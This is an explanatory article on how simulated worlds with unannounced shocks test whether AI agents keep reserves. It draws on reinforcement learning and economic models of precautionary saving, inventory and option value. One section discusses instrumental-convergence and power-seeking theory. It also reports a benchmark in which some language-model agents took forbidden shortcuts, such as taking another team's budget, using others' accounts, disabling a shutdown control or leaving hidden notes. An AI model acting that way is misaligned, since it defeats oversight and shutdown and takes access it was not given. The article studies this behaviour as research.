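# Unannounced shocks and changing demands in simulated worlds for AI agents

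## Reserves, shocks and preparation: the background

Researchers who study artificial agents often place them in simulated worlds, which are programs that model a shop, a town or an economy and respond to what the agent does. In some of these worlds, conditions change without warning. For example, a supplier fails, demand doubles, a recession sets in, or the operator assigns a new kind of task. An agent that has used up its resources may fail when this happens, but reserves can often keep it going. The topic belongs partly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score. It also matters to AI safety researchers, who want to know whether capable agents will gather resources without being told to.

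### A shopkeeper in a simulated town

A program might simulate a small town with one flour shop. Each morning, it shows the shopkeeper the stock on the shelves, the shop's cash and yesterday's sales. The shopkeeper decides how many sacks to order, what to charge, and whether to put any sacks in the back room. Then the program works out the day's trade.

The shopkeeper is the *agent*, the part of the system that makes choices. The customers, the supplier and the weather make up the *environment*, and the full situation at any moment is its *state*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it sees into an action. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action, here the day's profit in coins. An *episode* is one full run, say ninety days, after which the program resets the town.

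The standard mathematics appears in Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that must go on learning while their world changes. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, strongly affects whether an agent stores goods such as flour. Suppose rewards are discounted daily and a stored sack will earn a coin thirty days later than a sack sold today. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the later coin is worth about 0.74 of a coin now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is worth about 0.04, and storage is hardly ever worthwhile. Episode length has a similar effect. An agent that learns from separate episodes ignores anything that would happen after an episode ends,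 so a shopkeeper whose episodes last a week has no reason to keep stock for a shortage in week three.

The morning's screen also shows the shopkeeper only part of the town's state. It does not show whether the bridge on the supplier's road is close to collapse. Under this *partial observability*, the agent has to form a belief about the rest of the state from what it has seen so far.

A *shock* is a sudden change in the world that the agent does not control. For example, a bridge falls and no flour arrives for five days, or a festival fills the town and customers want three times the usual amount. *Changed demand* is any shift in what customers want, including a slow or permanent one, as when the town gradually develops a taste for rice. In all these cases, the shopkeeper's goal is still profit. A *changed goal* replaces that goal with another, as when the operator starts scoring the shop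 by the number of households it feeds.

A *reserve* is whatever the agent holds beyond its current needs and can use later. Flour and cash are both reserves, but they protect against different things. Stored flour helps when a broken bridge stops deliveries, because the agent can't buy more flour then, even with cash. If the town switches to rice, the flour is little help and the agent needs cash to buy rice.

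A world whose rules, rewards or demands change over time is a *non-stationary environment*. Khetarpal and colleagues classify such worlds by what changes (the available actions, the rules, the reward, the observations) and by what drives the change. A storm that breaks the bridge is a "passive" driver, because the shopkeeper's actions don't affect it. If the shopkeeper's bulk buying pushes up the price of flour, the driver is "active", and the price rise is not a shock in the sense used here.

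The same town can also be described in two ways. In one, the rule for deliveries changed on day 20. In the other, the rule never changed and always depended on a hidden variable, whether the bridge was sound. Khetarpal and colleagues treat these as formally equivalent, because adding the hidden variable to the state makes the rules constant again. The second description is more useful for thinking about reserves, since an agent can have an *expectation* about a hidden variable, meaning a probability that it assigns to a future event. Forming an expectation requires some regularity, because arbitrary change, according to the survey, gives an agent no consistent signal to learn from. A designer who hopes to see agents prepare for shocks therefore needs a fixed *distribution* (which events can happen, and how often) and a separate *draw* from it for each run (what happens this time).

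### Preparation and adaptation

*Preparation* is an action that uses time or resources before a shock and helps the agent only if the shock comes. *Adaptation* is changing behaviour after the shock has begun. People tend to use words like "robustness" or "resilience" for both, and a test can easily measure one and miss the other.

Suppose three shops, Alder's, Birch's and Cole's, each normally sell ten sacks a day at a profit of one coin a sack. A bridge collapses, and their usual supplier delivers nothing for five days. Alder's has fifty sacks in the back room, which cost 20 coins to store over the preceding weeks. It keeps selling ten a day without changing how it works. Birch's has no reserve, but it finds a more expensive supplier across the river and from the third day sells ten sacks a day at half the usual profit. Cole's has no reserve either and keeps ordering from the usual supplier,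 which cannot deliver.

| Shop | Storage cost before the shock | Profit during the shock | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Birch's | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Cole's | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test that starts on the morning the bridge falls, with every back room empty, measures only adaptation. Birch's shop does well, and Alder's looks as bad as Cole's. If an inspector instead counts sacks the evening before, Alder's shop stands out, but Birch's and Cole's look the same. Preparation and adaptation both affect total profit, so it cannot be used to separate them. If Birch's new supplier had delivered from the first day and left the shop 60 per cent of its usual profit, it too would have netted 30 coins, but through adaptation rather than preparation.

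In the run where the bridge holds, Alder's shop is 20 coins behind the other two if its reserve goes unused. Judged on that run alone, the reserve would look like a mistake. Whether it was one depends on how often bridges fall in this town, so a fair comparison has to cover the distribution of runs rather than a single run.

Research on continual learning has focused more on adapting to change than on preparing for it. Khetarpal and colleagues list seven desirable qualities in an agent that learns throughout its life, including retaining old abilities, adapting efficiently to change and recovering quickly. The list does not include making a sacrifice now to prepare for a change that has not yet happened. Their example of a taxi-driving agent comes closer to this. Demand differs between the morning rush, lunchtime and the evening rush, and an agent that learns only from the current hour will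 lose its skill at the others. An agent that correctly judges how much of its future each pattern will take up can stay practised at all of them. However, it is keeping skills ready rather than stock, and it does not have to give up sales today to do so.

### Why safety researchers want resources to pay off later

Interest in this topic within AI safety goes back to the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom (2012) argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because a few things are useful for almost any goal. These intermediate goals include acquiring resources, self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change, and improving one's own abilities and technology. If he is right, a shopkeeper that wants profit, one that wants to feed households and one that wants to repaint the town hall should all gather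 resources.

A world in which resources have no later use cannot test this thesis. If flour spoils overnight, cash disappears at the end of each day and nothing ever goes wrong, any sensible agent will store nothing, so its behavior is no evidence against the thesis. An agent that did stockpile flour there would be acting out of habit or confusion, which is no evidence for the thesis either. A useful test needs a town where keeping a reserve requires giving something up today, where the reserve may be worth more later, and where agents with different goals face the same shortages. The goals need to differ because the thesis is about convergence, and a single profit-seeking shopkeeper that stores flour is evidence only about profit-seeking.

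*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known formal result on keeping options open. It defines the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible reward functions. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end with a single possible future has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random draws averages 2/3.

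In the main argument, an agent reaches a fork where the right-hand road leads to a copy of everything on the left, plus something extra. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching places makes right the better choice. So across all the reshuffled versions of any reward function, right is best at least as often as left. Shutdown is usually a dead end in these models, and a related theorem for agents that maximise long-run average reward implies that most reward functions favour avoiding it.

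Turner and colleagues address resources only in their discussion, where they "conjecture" that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. A longer treatment of the same theory, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still presents the claim that optimal policies seek nearly all available resources as speculation. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that the step to resources comes "without extended argument", and he doubts that the theorems can supply one. He also challenges the method of counting states. If the single shutdown state were replaced with a large, closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, the same reasoning would imply that most reward functions favour entering the network and staying there. If that seems absurd, then counting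 states is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches a similar conclusion using decision theory. He supposes that an agent's desires are picked at random from all possible desires and asks which choices become more likely than chance. He finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later, but none towards acquiring resources. This is partly because a thing can be useful to have and still not be worth getting. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to hoard anything. Similarly, once the shopkeeper has turned coins into flour, it can't spend them on salt or on repairing the roof, so a reserve closes some options while it opens others.

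The critics have not shown that agents will not accumulate resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Whether agents accumulate resources therefore remains an empirical question about particular agents in particular worlds, and the design of those worlds matters.

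The closest to a direct test so far is the benchmark in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026). It tests agents, which are large language models that decide what to do and act through software tools, on seven office-like computer jobs. Each job has an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as moving cloud credits from another team's budget without approval, using someone else's account to get computing time, or disabling the control that is about to shut a machine down. Each job has eight versions that differ in one respect at a time, such as whether policy forbids the shortcut. Ten models attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

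The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference to the rate, but blocking the official route raised it from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210. The most instructive comparison for designing simulated worlds is between two versions that both permitted the shortcut. Its use fell by 7.6 percentage points when it no longer helped with the job, so usefulness affects behaviour even when permission is held constant. The same comparison would work for reserves. A designer could run the town with and without shortages and see whether the back room fills up only when there are shortages.

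The benchmark is weak evidence about reserves, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not present it as evidence about them. The jobs are short, and an agent that moves another team's credits is covering a shortage it can already see, which is closer to Birch's late search for a supplier than to Alder's full back room. In one job the shortcut is to leave hidden notes for future sessions, which does involve storing something for later. But that job was not among the three that produced 73 of the 86 cases, and the benchmark has no long-running memory in which such notes could become useful. The researchers also stress that they recorded behaviour, not motives, and that shortcuts on a task do not by themselves confirm the convergence thesis.

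### Where an expectation comes from

A shopkeeper agent that stores flour in case a bridge breaks must in some sense expect that the bridge may break, even if the expectation is only a tendency built into its policy. This expectation could have come from three places.

An agent's habit of keeping a reserve could come from training. If the bridge fell in a tenth of its thousands of training episodes, learning may have favoured policies that keep some flour back. The agent may simply have learned to order twelve sacks when ten would be enough, without representing bridges at all.

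Within a single episode, an agent that has never seen a shortage could still infer from evidence in the world that one is becoming more likely. Deliveries might arrive later each week, the supplier might raise its price, or a customer might mention cracks in the stonework. Partial observability calls for this kind of inference, and it should be visible in the agent's reserve, which ought to grow when the clues appear and stay small when they do not.

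The third possibility is prior knowledge from outside the simulated town. A language model has already read a great deal about harvests, wars and shopkeeping when it starts running a shop. It may keep a spare week of flour on the first morning, with no training in this town and no clues, simply because the careful shopkeepers it has read about did so. This makes its behaviour harder to interpret than that of an agent trained from scratch. If it stores fifty sacks, it may have estimated this town's risks, or it may be following a general notion of prudence that would lead it to store fifty sacks even in a town where bridges never fall.

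## When a reserve is worth holding

To judge whether a reserve of fifty sacks suits a town's risks, we need to know how many a shopkeeper who knew the odds would keep. In a simple case, a short calculation gives the number.

### The holding rule

Suppose the shop supplies the town's bakers under contract and pays a penalty for every sack it fails to deliver. It can keep a reserve of $s$ sacks, each with a *carrying cost* of $c$ coins per period. In each period, a shock comes with probability $h$, the *hazard*, and the bakers then need a random number $D$ of sacks from the reserve before deliveries resume. Each sack the shop can hand over saves it $b$ coins, net of what the sack would have sold for on the market. The shop can resell any unused sacks for what it paid. The shopkeeper is *risk-neutral* and cares only about the average number of coins.

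Now add one more sack to the $s$ already in the back room. It costs $c$ whatever happens. It saves $b$ only if a shock comes and the bakers need more than $s$ sacks, so its average saving is $h \times b \times P(D > s)$. The shopkeeper should go on adding sacks for as long as this is more than $c$. The best stock, $s^*$, is the point where the two are equal:

$$P(D > s^*) = \frac{c}{hb}$$

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, even the first sack costs at least as much as it saves on average, so it is best to hold no reserve.

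Let $c$ be 1 coin and $b$ be 100 coins, and let $D$ be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50 sacks. Then $P(D > s)$ is $1 - s/50$, and the rule gives these results:

| Hazard per period | $c/(hb)$ | Best stock (sacks) | Average gain per period over holding nothing (coins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 0.01 or less | 1 or more | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, where the hazard is 0.01, the shopkeeper is right to store nothing even though a shock costs an unprepared shop 2,500 coins on average, because shocks are too rare to justify the cost of storage between them. An empty back room is therefore a sign of carelessness only if the hazard is high enough to make a reserve worthwhile. The rule also works in reverse, so an observed stock indicates the hazard that the agent seems to expect, although a stock of zero shows only that this hazard is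 no higher than 0.01.

Profit shows errors in the size of the reserve much less clearly than stock does. At a hazard of 0.05, a shop that holds 50 sacks instead of 40 gains 75 coins a period rather than 80, a difference that would take very many runs to detect. Larger errors matter more, especially when the shop holds too little. Holding 40 sacks when the true hazard is 0.01 loses 16 coins a period, while holding none when the true hazard is 0.05 gives up a gain of 80.

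In these worlds, the agent isn't told the hazard $h$. For a single period, a risk-neutral agent can use its average guess instead, because the average saving from a given stock is proportional to $h$. If it thinks hazards of 0.01 and 0.05 are equally likely, it should act as though the hazard were 0.03 and hold about 33 sacks.

The holding rule is a version of the *newsvendor problem* from operations research. A newspaper seller must buy the day's copies before knowing how many customers will come, and unsold copies are worthless by evening. If a copy costs 1 coin and sells for 4, the seller should buy copies until the chance of selling one more falls to 1/4, the cost divided by the price. The shopkeeper's problem has the same form, with the carrying cost $c$ in place of the cost of a copy and $b$ in place of the price. The chance of needing one more sack is $hP(D > s)$, since in most periods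 nobody needs the reserve. Setting this equal to $c/b$ gives the holding rule.

The problem seems to go back to Francis Edgeworth, who in 1888 worked out how much cash a bank should keep to meet random withdrawals. In experiments, people tend to order stock in amounts too close to average demand and too close to the most recent demand. An agent that leaned too heavily on recent demand would hold too little before its first shock and too much just after it.

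### Choices that cannot be undone

The shopkeeper in the holding rule can reverse any decision by reselling the flour, but many decisions can't be reversed. Suppose a neighbour offers 60 coins for the back room itself and will make the same offer next year. Once the shopkeeper sells the room, there is no way to get it back. The room will be worth 100 coins if the town turns out to be prone to shortages and nothing if it doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. The room is worth 50 coins on average, so selling today for 60 seems right.

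But a shopkeeper who waits a year will know which kind of town it is. The shopkeeper can then keep the room if the town is shortage-prone, where it is worth 100 coins, or sell it for 60 if the town is safe. The average is 80 coins, so waiting is worth 20 coins more than selling now, ignoring any cost of the delay.

These 20 coins are an *option value*, the extra worth of a resource because it keeps future choices open under uncertainty. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, introduced the idea into environmental economics, where the typical irreversible choice is to build on wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a two-period version. Write $B_0$ for the later benefit if the land stays wild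 and $B_1$ for the later benefit if someone has built on it, both unknown today. The option value is

$$E[\max(B_0, B_1)] - \max(E[B_0], E[B_1])$$

where $E$ stands for the average over everything that might happen. The first term belongs to someone who learns the benefits and then chooses, and the second to someone who chooses now on the averages. The difference is never negative, because choosing the better option in each case can't do worse than choosing one option for all cases. For the back room, it is 80 minus 60.

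This argument requires both irreversibility and learning but, as Fisher stresses, not a dislike of risk. If the shopkeeper will know no more next year than today, the first term falls to 60 and there is nothing to gain by waiting. So in a simulated town with no evidence about its hazard, an agent has no reason of this kind to keep its options open. If the shop could not resell flour, buying it would be the irreversible step, and option value would favour holding cash instead, especially when the agent's tasks can change.

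The original results cover all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build at all, and are harder to extend to an agent that can commit a little or a lot. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that irreversibility favours delay in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but that the effect fails for agents that strongly need steady consumption from one period to the next.

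### Prudence

So far the agent has been scored only on its average coins. Many simulated worlds score agents differently, for instance by how well the town's households eat, with each extra meal counting for less than the one before. An agent with such a score is *risk-averse*, meaning it prefers a sure 100 coins to an even chance of 50 or 150. Not every risk-averse agent builds a larger reserve when its future becomes less certain.

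The extra saving depends on a different property, *prudence*. Let $u$ be the agent's utility, the score it gets from consuming a given amount, and $u'$ its marginal utility, the worth of one more coin. Risk aversion means marginal utility falls as the agent gets richer. Prudence means it falls steeply when the agent is poor and more gently when it is rich, so a bad outcome raises the worth of a coin by more than an equally large good outcome lowers it. *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1990) showed that the theory of precautionary saving has the same mathematical structure as the theory of risk aversion, but uses the next higher derivatives of $u$. The usual measure of risk aversion is $-u''/u'$, and the matching measure of prudence is $-u'''/u''$.

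A two-period model in Light and Perlroth (2021), in *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders*, makes the difference easy to see. An agent has wealth $x$ today, saves $s$ of it, and receives an uncertain income $y$ tomorrow. With no interest on savings, it chooses $s$ to maximise

$$u(x - s) + E[u(s + y)]$$

Let $x$ be 100 coins and let $u$ be the logarithm of consumption, which makes the agent prudent. If tomorrow's income is certain to be 100 coins, the agent saves nothing. If it is 50 or 150 with equal probability, the average is the same, but the agent saves about 11 coins. An agent with a quadratic utility function also dislikes the gamble, but it saves nothing in either case because its marginal utility is linear. A designer can therefore create or remove a reserve by changing the scoring formula, without changing the simulated world.

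Light and Perlroth also explain why the effect of risk on saving is hard to isolate. Better prospects reduce saving, and for a prudent agent riskier prospects increase it. If a designer adds supply failures to a town, the future becomes both poorer on average and less certain, and both changes increase saving. A larger reserve would not show that the agent was responding to uncertainty. Festivals that bring a rush of customers make the future richer and riskier, so the two effects on saving oppose each other. The effect of risk is larger if marginal utility is curved enough, and this happens more easily when the agent is poor.

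In the model from *A Tractable Model of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Toche, 2009), workers can lose their jobs permanently. When the risk of job loss rises, wages grow faster for those who stay employed, by just enough to leave expected income unchanged. Any change in saving therefore comes from the risk alone. A designer could do the same in the simulated town by making quiet days slightly more profitable when bridges fall more often.

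### Buffer stocks and long shocks

An agent that lives through many periods has to build up a reserve, draw it down and rebuild it. Deaton (1989), in *Saving and Liquidity Constraints*, studied impatient consumers who cannot borrow. Without uncertainty, they would spend whatever they had. When income is uncertain, they spend everything if their cash on hand (savings plus this period's income) is below a critical level, and carry some forward if it is above. Their savings act as a *buffer stock*, a term Carroll (1992) adopted for a similar model without the borrowing limit. In such models, the fear of bad times grows as savings shrink, and the agent's target is the level of savings at which this fear balances its impatience.

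A small buffer of savings can substantially reduce swings in consumption. In one of Deaton's simulations, income varied independently from period to period around an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Consumption had a standard deviation of only 4.9, although savings were usually less than a tenth of one period's income. A consumer can always save part of an unusually good income, but even under the best possible plan, a run of bad draws can exhaust the savings, and consumption then falls with income.

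The length of shocks therefore matters as much as their frequency. When Deaton made bad periods more likely to follow other bad periods, the buffer became more expensive and less useful. Consumption varied about two-thirds as much as income when the correlation between one period's income and the next was 0.5, and 94 per cent as much when it was 0.9. If every change in income is permanent, impatient consumers who cannot borrow do best to hold no savings. In the town, a reserve of flour helps if the bridge is down for five days. If nobody ever rebuilds the bridge, the reserve only postpones the day when the shop has to find another supplier, and how well the shop does will depend on how well it adapts.

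A permanent loss has a different effect when the agent can save enough to live on afterwards. The workers of Carroll and Toche cannot adapt, because they never find another job, so they save for it instead. With logarithmic utility, and with wages growing at the rate of interest, their formula reduces to

$$\text{target reserve} \approx \frac{1}{\delta\,(1 + \delta/h)}$$

in years of income, where $\delta$ is the yearly rate at which the worker discounts the future. If $\delta$ is 0.05, a hazard of 0.05 a year gives a target of ten years' income. A hazard of 0.02 gives 5.7 years and a hazard of 0.01 gives 3.3. These reserves are enormous because the loss is total and lasts for ever. The shape is also different from that of the holding rule. The risk-neutral shopkeeper stores nothing once the hazard is 0.01 or less, while the worker still wants about five months' income at a hazard of one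 in a thousand.

### When one shortfall ends the run

Some worlds close a shop the first time it fails to meet its obligations. Under such a *survival constraint*, a shortfall costs the shop the penalty and everything it would have earned later as well. Call the value of the rest of the run $V$. One more sack still saves $b$ whenever demand exceeds the stock. It also saves the shop itself if demand turns out to be exactly the amount that this one sack covers, which has a probability of 1/50 once a shock has come. The best stock now satisfies

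$$h\left(b\,P(D > s^*) + \frac{V}{50}\right) = c$$

At a hazard of 0.01, where the holding rule gave a reserve of zero, this works out at $V/100$ sacks, up to the maximum of 50. A shop with 2,500 coins of future profit at stake should hold 25 sacks, and one with 5,000 or more should hold enough to cover every possible shock. The shopkeeper is still risk-neutral and is cautious only because of the rules of the world.

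The calculation also implies that the right reserve shrinks as the run nears its end. If the shop earns 50 coins a period and has 50 periods left, $V$ is roughly 2,500 coins. With 10 periods left, $V$ is 500 and the best reserve is 5 sacks. An agent that knows when the run will end should therefore sell most of its stock beforehand. A researcher who counts sacks only on the last day could mistake this good planning for a lack of preparation.

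Softer versions of the constraint have similar effects. Carroll and Toche point out that a firm with a risk-neutral manager may still behave prudently if lenders charge it more as its cash runs down, because each lost coin then hurts more than the one before. Setbacks can also compound. *Precarity* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and colleagues, 2021) simulates households with incomes and wealth taken from American statistics and puts them through ten monthly rounds of decisions about benefits. A bad decision could cut a household's income by a tenth, leaving it weaker for the next round. The same kind of setback did far more lasting damage to some income groups than to others. The cost of one shortfall, taken alone, can therefore be too low a figure for $b$, though the simulation does not test how large a reserve should be.

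### What a world needs before reserves matter

Reserves can be worthless even in a town with many shocks. They determine which agents do well only if goods keep, emergency supply is expensive or slow, nobody rescues an agent that runs short, and holding a reserve costs something. The shop example shows how much each condition matters. At a hazard of 0.05, the shop's best reserve is 40 sacks.

Suppose flour costs 5 coins a sack and spoils by the end of the period. The first sack in the reserve still saves 100 coins in one period out of twenty, or 5 coins on average. But storing it costs 1 coin every period, and in the other nineteen periods the shopkeeper also loses the 5 coins spent on the flour. The average cost is 5.75 coins, which is more than the sack saves, so the shopkeeper should store nothing.

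A cheap emergency market has the same effect. If the shop can buy flour at once during a shock by paying a premium over the usual price, a stored sack no longer saves the 100-coin penalty. It saves only the premium, which takes the place of $b$ in the holding rule:

| Hazard per period | Best stock with no emergency market | Best stock at a premium of 50 coins | Best stock at a premium of 20 coins |
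|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a premium of 20 coins, a shop in this town would be wrong to hold a reserve. A shop that kept 40 sacks would be 16 coins a period worse off than a shop that kept none. This is true even though a shock costs an unprepared shop 500 coins on average, a loss that anyone watching the run would notice. In general, a reserve has no value to a risk-neutral agent when the premium is $c/h$ or less.

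A reserve regains some of its value when emergency supplies arrive late. If emergency flour costs no more than usual but arrives only after the bakers have asked for their first ten sacks, the shop should hold ten sacks to cover the wait. Credit is another kind of emergency supply, at least for shocks that money can fix. *Household Saving in LDCs* argues that poor households have a reason to save in good times simply because a loan may be unavailable when they need it most.

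Rescue also lowers $b$. If the town council refunds 80 coins of every 100-coin penalty, each stored sack saves the shop only 20 coins, and the shop should again hold none. A simulation may have a similar effect by accident, for instance by topping up a bankrupt agent's account so that the run can continue.

People do respond to this kind of protection. In *Knowing When to Splurge* (Manger and Matthews, 2021), 1,214 Canadian adults played a saving game in which they earned an income for 18 periods and then lived off their savings for six. In every period they faced an expense of between 2 and 10 units. They knew roughly how likely each expense was, but not when the large ones would come. Some players had compulsory insurance, which took 2 units a period and paid 5 units towards any expense of 7 or more. The insured players finished with about 6 units less in savings, against an average of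 27, even after the researchers corrected for the income lost to premiums.

That is a fall of about a fifth, much less than the complete collapse in the flour example. Even with insurance, players still had to pay part of every large expense, and they needed savings for retirement in any case. Players also saved about 4 units more in later rounds than in the first, which the researchers suggest may reflect learning. The game is closer to a simulated world than most evidence on household saving, but its players had seen the odds in advance, unlike agents facing unannounced shocks.

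A carrying cost is needed for a different reason, because free storage makes reserves more attractive rather than less. If $c$ is zero, the shopkeeper following the holding rule keeps all 50 sacks at any hazard above zero. An agent that expects a shock every twenty periods would then hold as many sacks as one that expects a shock every ten thousand, and nobody could tell them apart by counting sacks.

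## How simulated worlds generate shocks

The holding rule takes the hazard and size of a shock as given. In a simulated world, both come from the *generator*, the part of the program that determines when a shock begins, how severe it is and how long it lasts. An agent can need different reserves under two generators that produce the same number of shocks a year, because one may provide more information for predicting them.

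### Calendars, records and dice

The simplest generator is a fixed calendar, in which the bridge closes on day 30 and day 60 of every run. An agent that has played a few runs can learn these dates. It should then fill the back room on day 29, pay for one night's storage and hold nothing for most of the run. A calendar suits regular changes such as seasons, but it can surprise an agent only at first. After that it tests memory, and memorising day 30 does not help an agent prepare for a collapse on day 35.

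A designer who doesn't want to invent shocks can replay a historical record, such as ten years of deliveries and prices from a real town. The sizes and lengths of the shocks are then realistic, but the record is only one draw from the process that produced it. If the bridge failed three times in those ten years, and the failures were independent, the true average could plausibly be anything from 0.6 to 8.8 failures a decade, so even an agent that has studied the whole record knows little about how often to expect one. The agent may also memorise the record or recognise it. For example, a language model that sees a price series starting in January 2020 can guess that the pandemic will disrupt it in March. Recorded prices also don't respond to the agent's actions, so it could buy all the flour in town just before a shortage without raising the price.

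With a constant hazard $h$, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 each morning and starts a shock if the number is below $h$. The designer sets $h$ and the distributions of shock size and length, which an agent can learn only by watching many shocks. This takes a long time, since at a hazard of 0.02 about one ninety-day run in six contains no shock. Once the agent knows the hazard, nothing during a run helps it predict the next shock. A bridge that has stood for sixty days is as likely to fall tomorrow as one that reopened yesterday. The best reserve is therefore the same every day, so an agent that has estimated the risk may behave identically to one that stores flour out of habit.

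Clustered shocks make the recent past informative. The designer gives the town two hidden *regimes*, calm and troubled, and sets a hazard for each and the chance of moving between them. Suppose the hazard is 0.01 a day in calm times and 0.10 in troubled times. A calm town becomes troubled with probability 0.02 a day, and a troubled town becomes calm with probability 0.08. The town is then troubled a fifth of the time, and the average hazard is 0.028. If each shock is over within a day and the costs are those used for the holding rule, the best stock depends on what the agent knows:

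| What the agent knows | Chance that the town is troubled | Best stock (sacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average hazard | – | 32 |
| The generator, after a long quiet spell | 12% | 25 |
| The generator, the day after a shock ends that spell | 53% | 41 |

In this town, an agent that adds to its reserve after a shock is forecasting well. In a constant-hazard town, an agent that already knew the hazard would be wrong to do the same, like people in newsvendor experiments who chase the latest demand. A researcher has to run the agent in both towns to tell forecasting from habit. Regimes are also hard to learn, because the agent must infer four probabilities from a few shocks. If a regime usually outlasts a run, most runs will not contain a change of regime.

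### A car dealer under shock

*Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (Cho, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated used-car dealer that faces unannounced shocks. The dealer sells budget, mid-range and premium cars. At the start of each period, one policy sets a target stock for each class, and the program orders enough cars to reach it, which arrive after a delay. Customers then come in one at a time, and a second policy sets the prices each one sees. Storing a car costs $200 to $600 a period, and the dealer pays a penalty for lost sales.

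Customer numbers follow a seasonal calendar that repeats every 52 periods. The generator adds shocks to this through two channels. A supply shock cuts the number of ordered cars that the supplier will deliver:

$$q^{\text{filled}} = \lfloor f q \rfloor, \qquad 0 < f \le 1$$

Here $q$ is the number ordered, $f$ is the fraction filled, and the brackets mean rounding down. With $f = 0.1$, an order for 40 premium cars brings only four. In one version, the program shuffles fractions such as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 among the three classes at each shock, so the scarcest class may change. Deliveries may also take longer.

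A demand shock multiplies the usual number of customers, $N$, by a factor $m$, subject to a minimum:

$$N^{\text{shock}} = \max(N_{\min},\, mN)$$

The program rounds $mN$ to a whole number. With $m = 1.5$, 200 customers become 300, and with $m = 0.5$ they become 100. The shock also changes which classes of car the customers want.

The dealer gets no warning of either kind of shock and learns of one only through its effects, such as missing deliveries or a crowded showroom. Cho and colleagues' mathematical model is a regime model, in which a shock is an unlikely move from a normal state to a disrupted one. They don't state how likely that move was in the experiments, so nobody can calculate how large a reserve the dealer should have held.

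The main experiment compared four dealers. Two of them set their stock by a standard rule, which covers expected demand until the next delivery plus a safety margin that grows with the variability of demand. The other two learned their stock policy by reinforcement learning. Within each pair, one dealer added a fixed 30 per cent to the cost of each car, and the other learned its prices. Each dealer ran for 3,000 periods in each of 30 simulated histories. These are the average total profits from period 450 onwards, in millions of dollars:

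| Shocks | Neither learned | Stock learned | Prices learned | Both learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520.5 | 526.8 | 648.3 | 672.8 |
| Demand only | 517.2 | 522.9 | 667.2 | 677.1 |
| Supply only | 469.5 | 480.1 | 628.2 | 609.2 |
| Demand and supply together | 467.3 | 480.0 | 608.7 | 664.7 |

Learned prices account for most of the improvement in every row. Learning the stock policy as well made a clear difference only when both kinds of shock came together, raising profit by 9.2 per cent over learning prices alone. Under supply shocks alone, the dealer that learned both prices and the stock policy did slightly worse, though the confidence intervals overlap. In a second experiment, one long shock from period 3,000 to 3,300 combined restricted supply with alternating surges and slumps in demand. During that shock, the dealer that learned both earned 11.8 per cent more than the dealer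 that learned only prices.

This advantage seems to come from adapting to the shock rather than preparing for it. Just before a joint shock, the dealer that learned both policies had slightly fewer cars than the one that learned only prices. By the end of the shock it had more, probably because its higher prices made the stock last longer. In the long-shock experiment, the benefit of learning both policies together, beyond the separate benefits of each, was largest during the recovery, at about $53,000 per period. Over the shock as a whole, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

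The accounting also makes this world a weak test of reserves. The dealer pays for a car only when it sells the car, so unsold stock never ties up money. The training score for the pricing policy penalizes both unsold cars and running out. Cho and colleagues chose the weights on these penalties, and those weights partly determine how carefully the dealer protects its stock.

### Giving two agents the same luck

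In each of the 30 histories, all four dealers met the same customers and shocks. Simulation researchers call this technique *common random numbers*. It produces *matched worlds*, which are copies of one simulated world that share all random draws and differ only in the feature under test, in this case the dealer's policy.

Matching makes a comparison more precise because a lucky draw helps both agents and cancels out when the researcher subtracts one result from the other. If $A$ and $B$ are the profits of two agents, then

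$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

where Var is the variance and Cov the covariance, which is positive when the two profits rise and fall together. Suppose each shopkeeper's profit has a standard deviation of 100 coins. In separate worlds, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 141 coins. In matched worlds where the two profits have a correlation of 0.9, this falls to 45 coins, and a researcher needs only a tenth as many runs to measure the difference equally well. This would help with comparisons such as the one between 40 and 50 sacks, where the average gain differs by only 5 coins a period.

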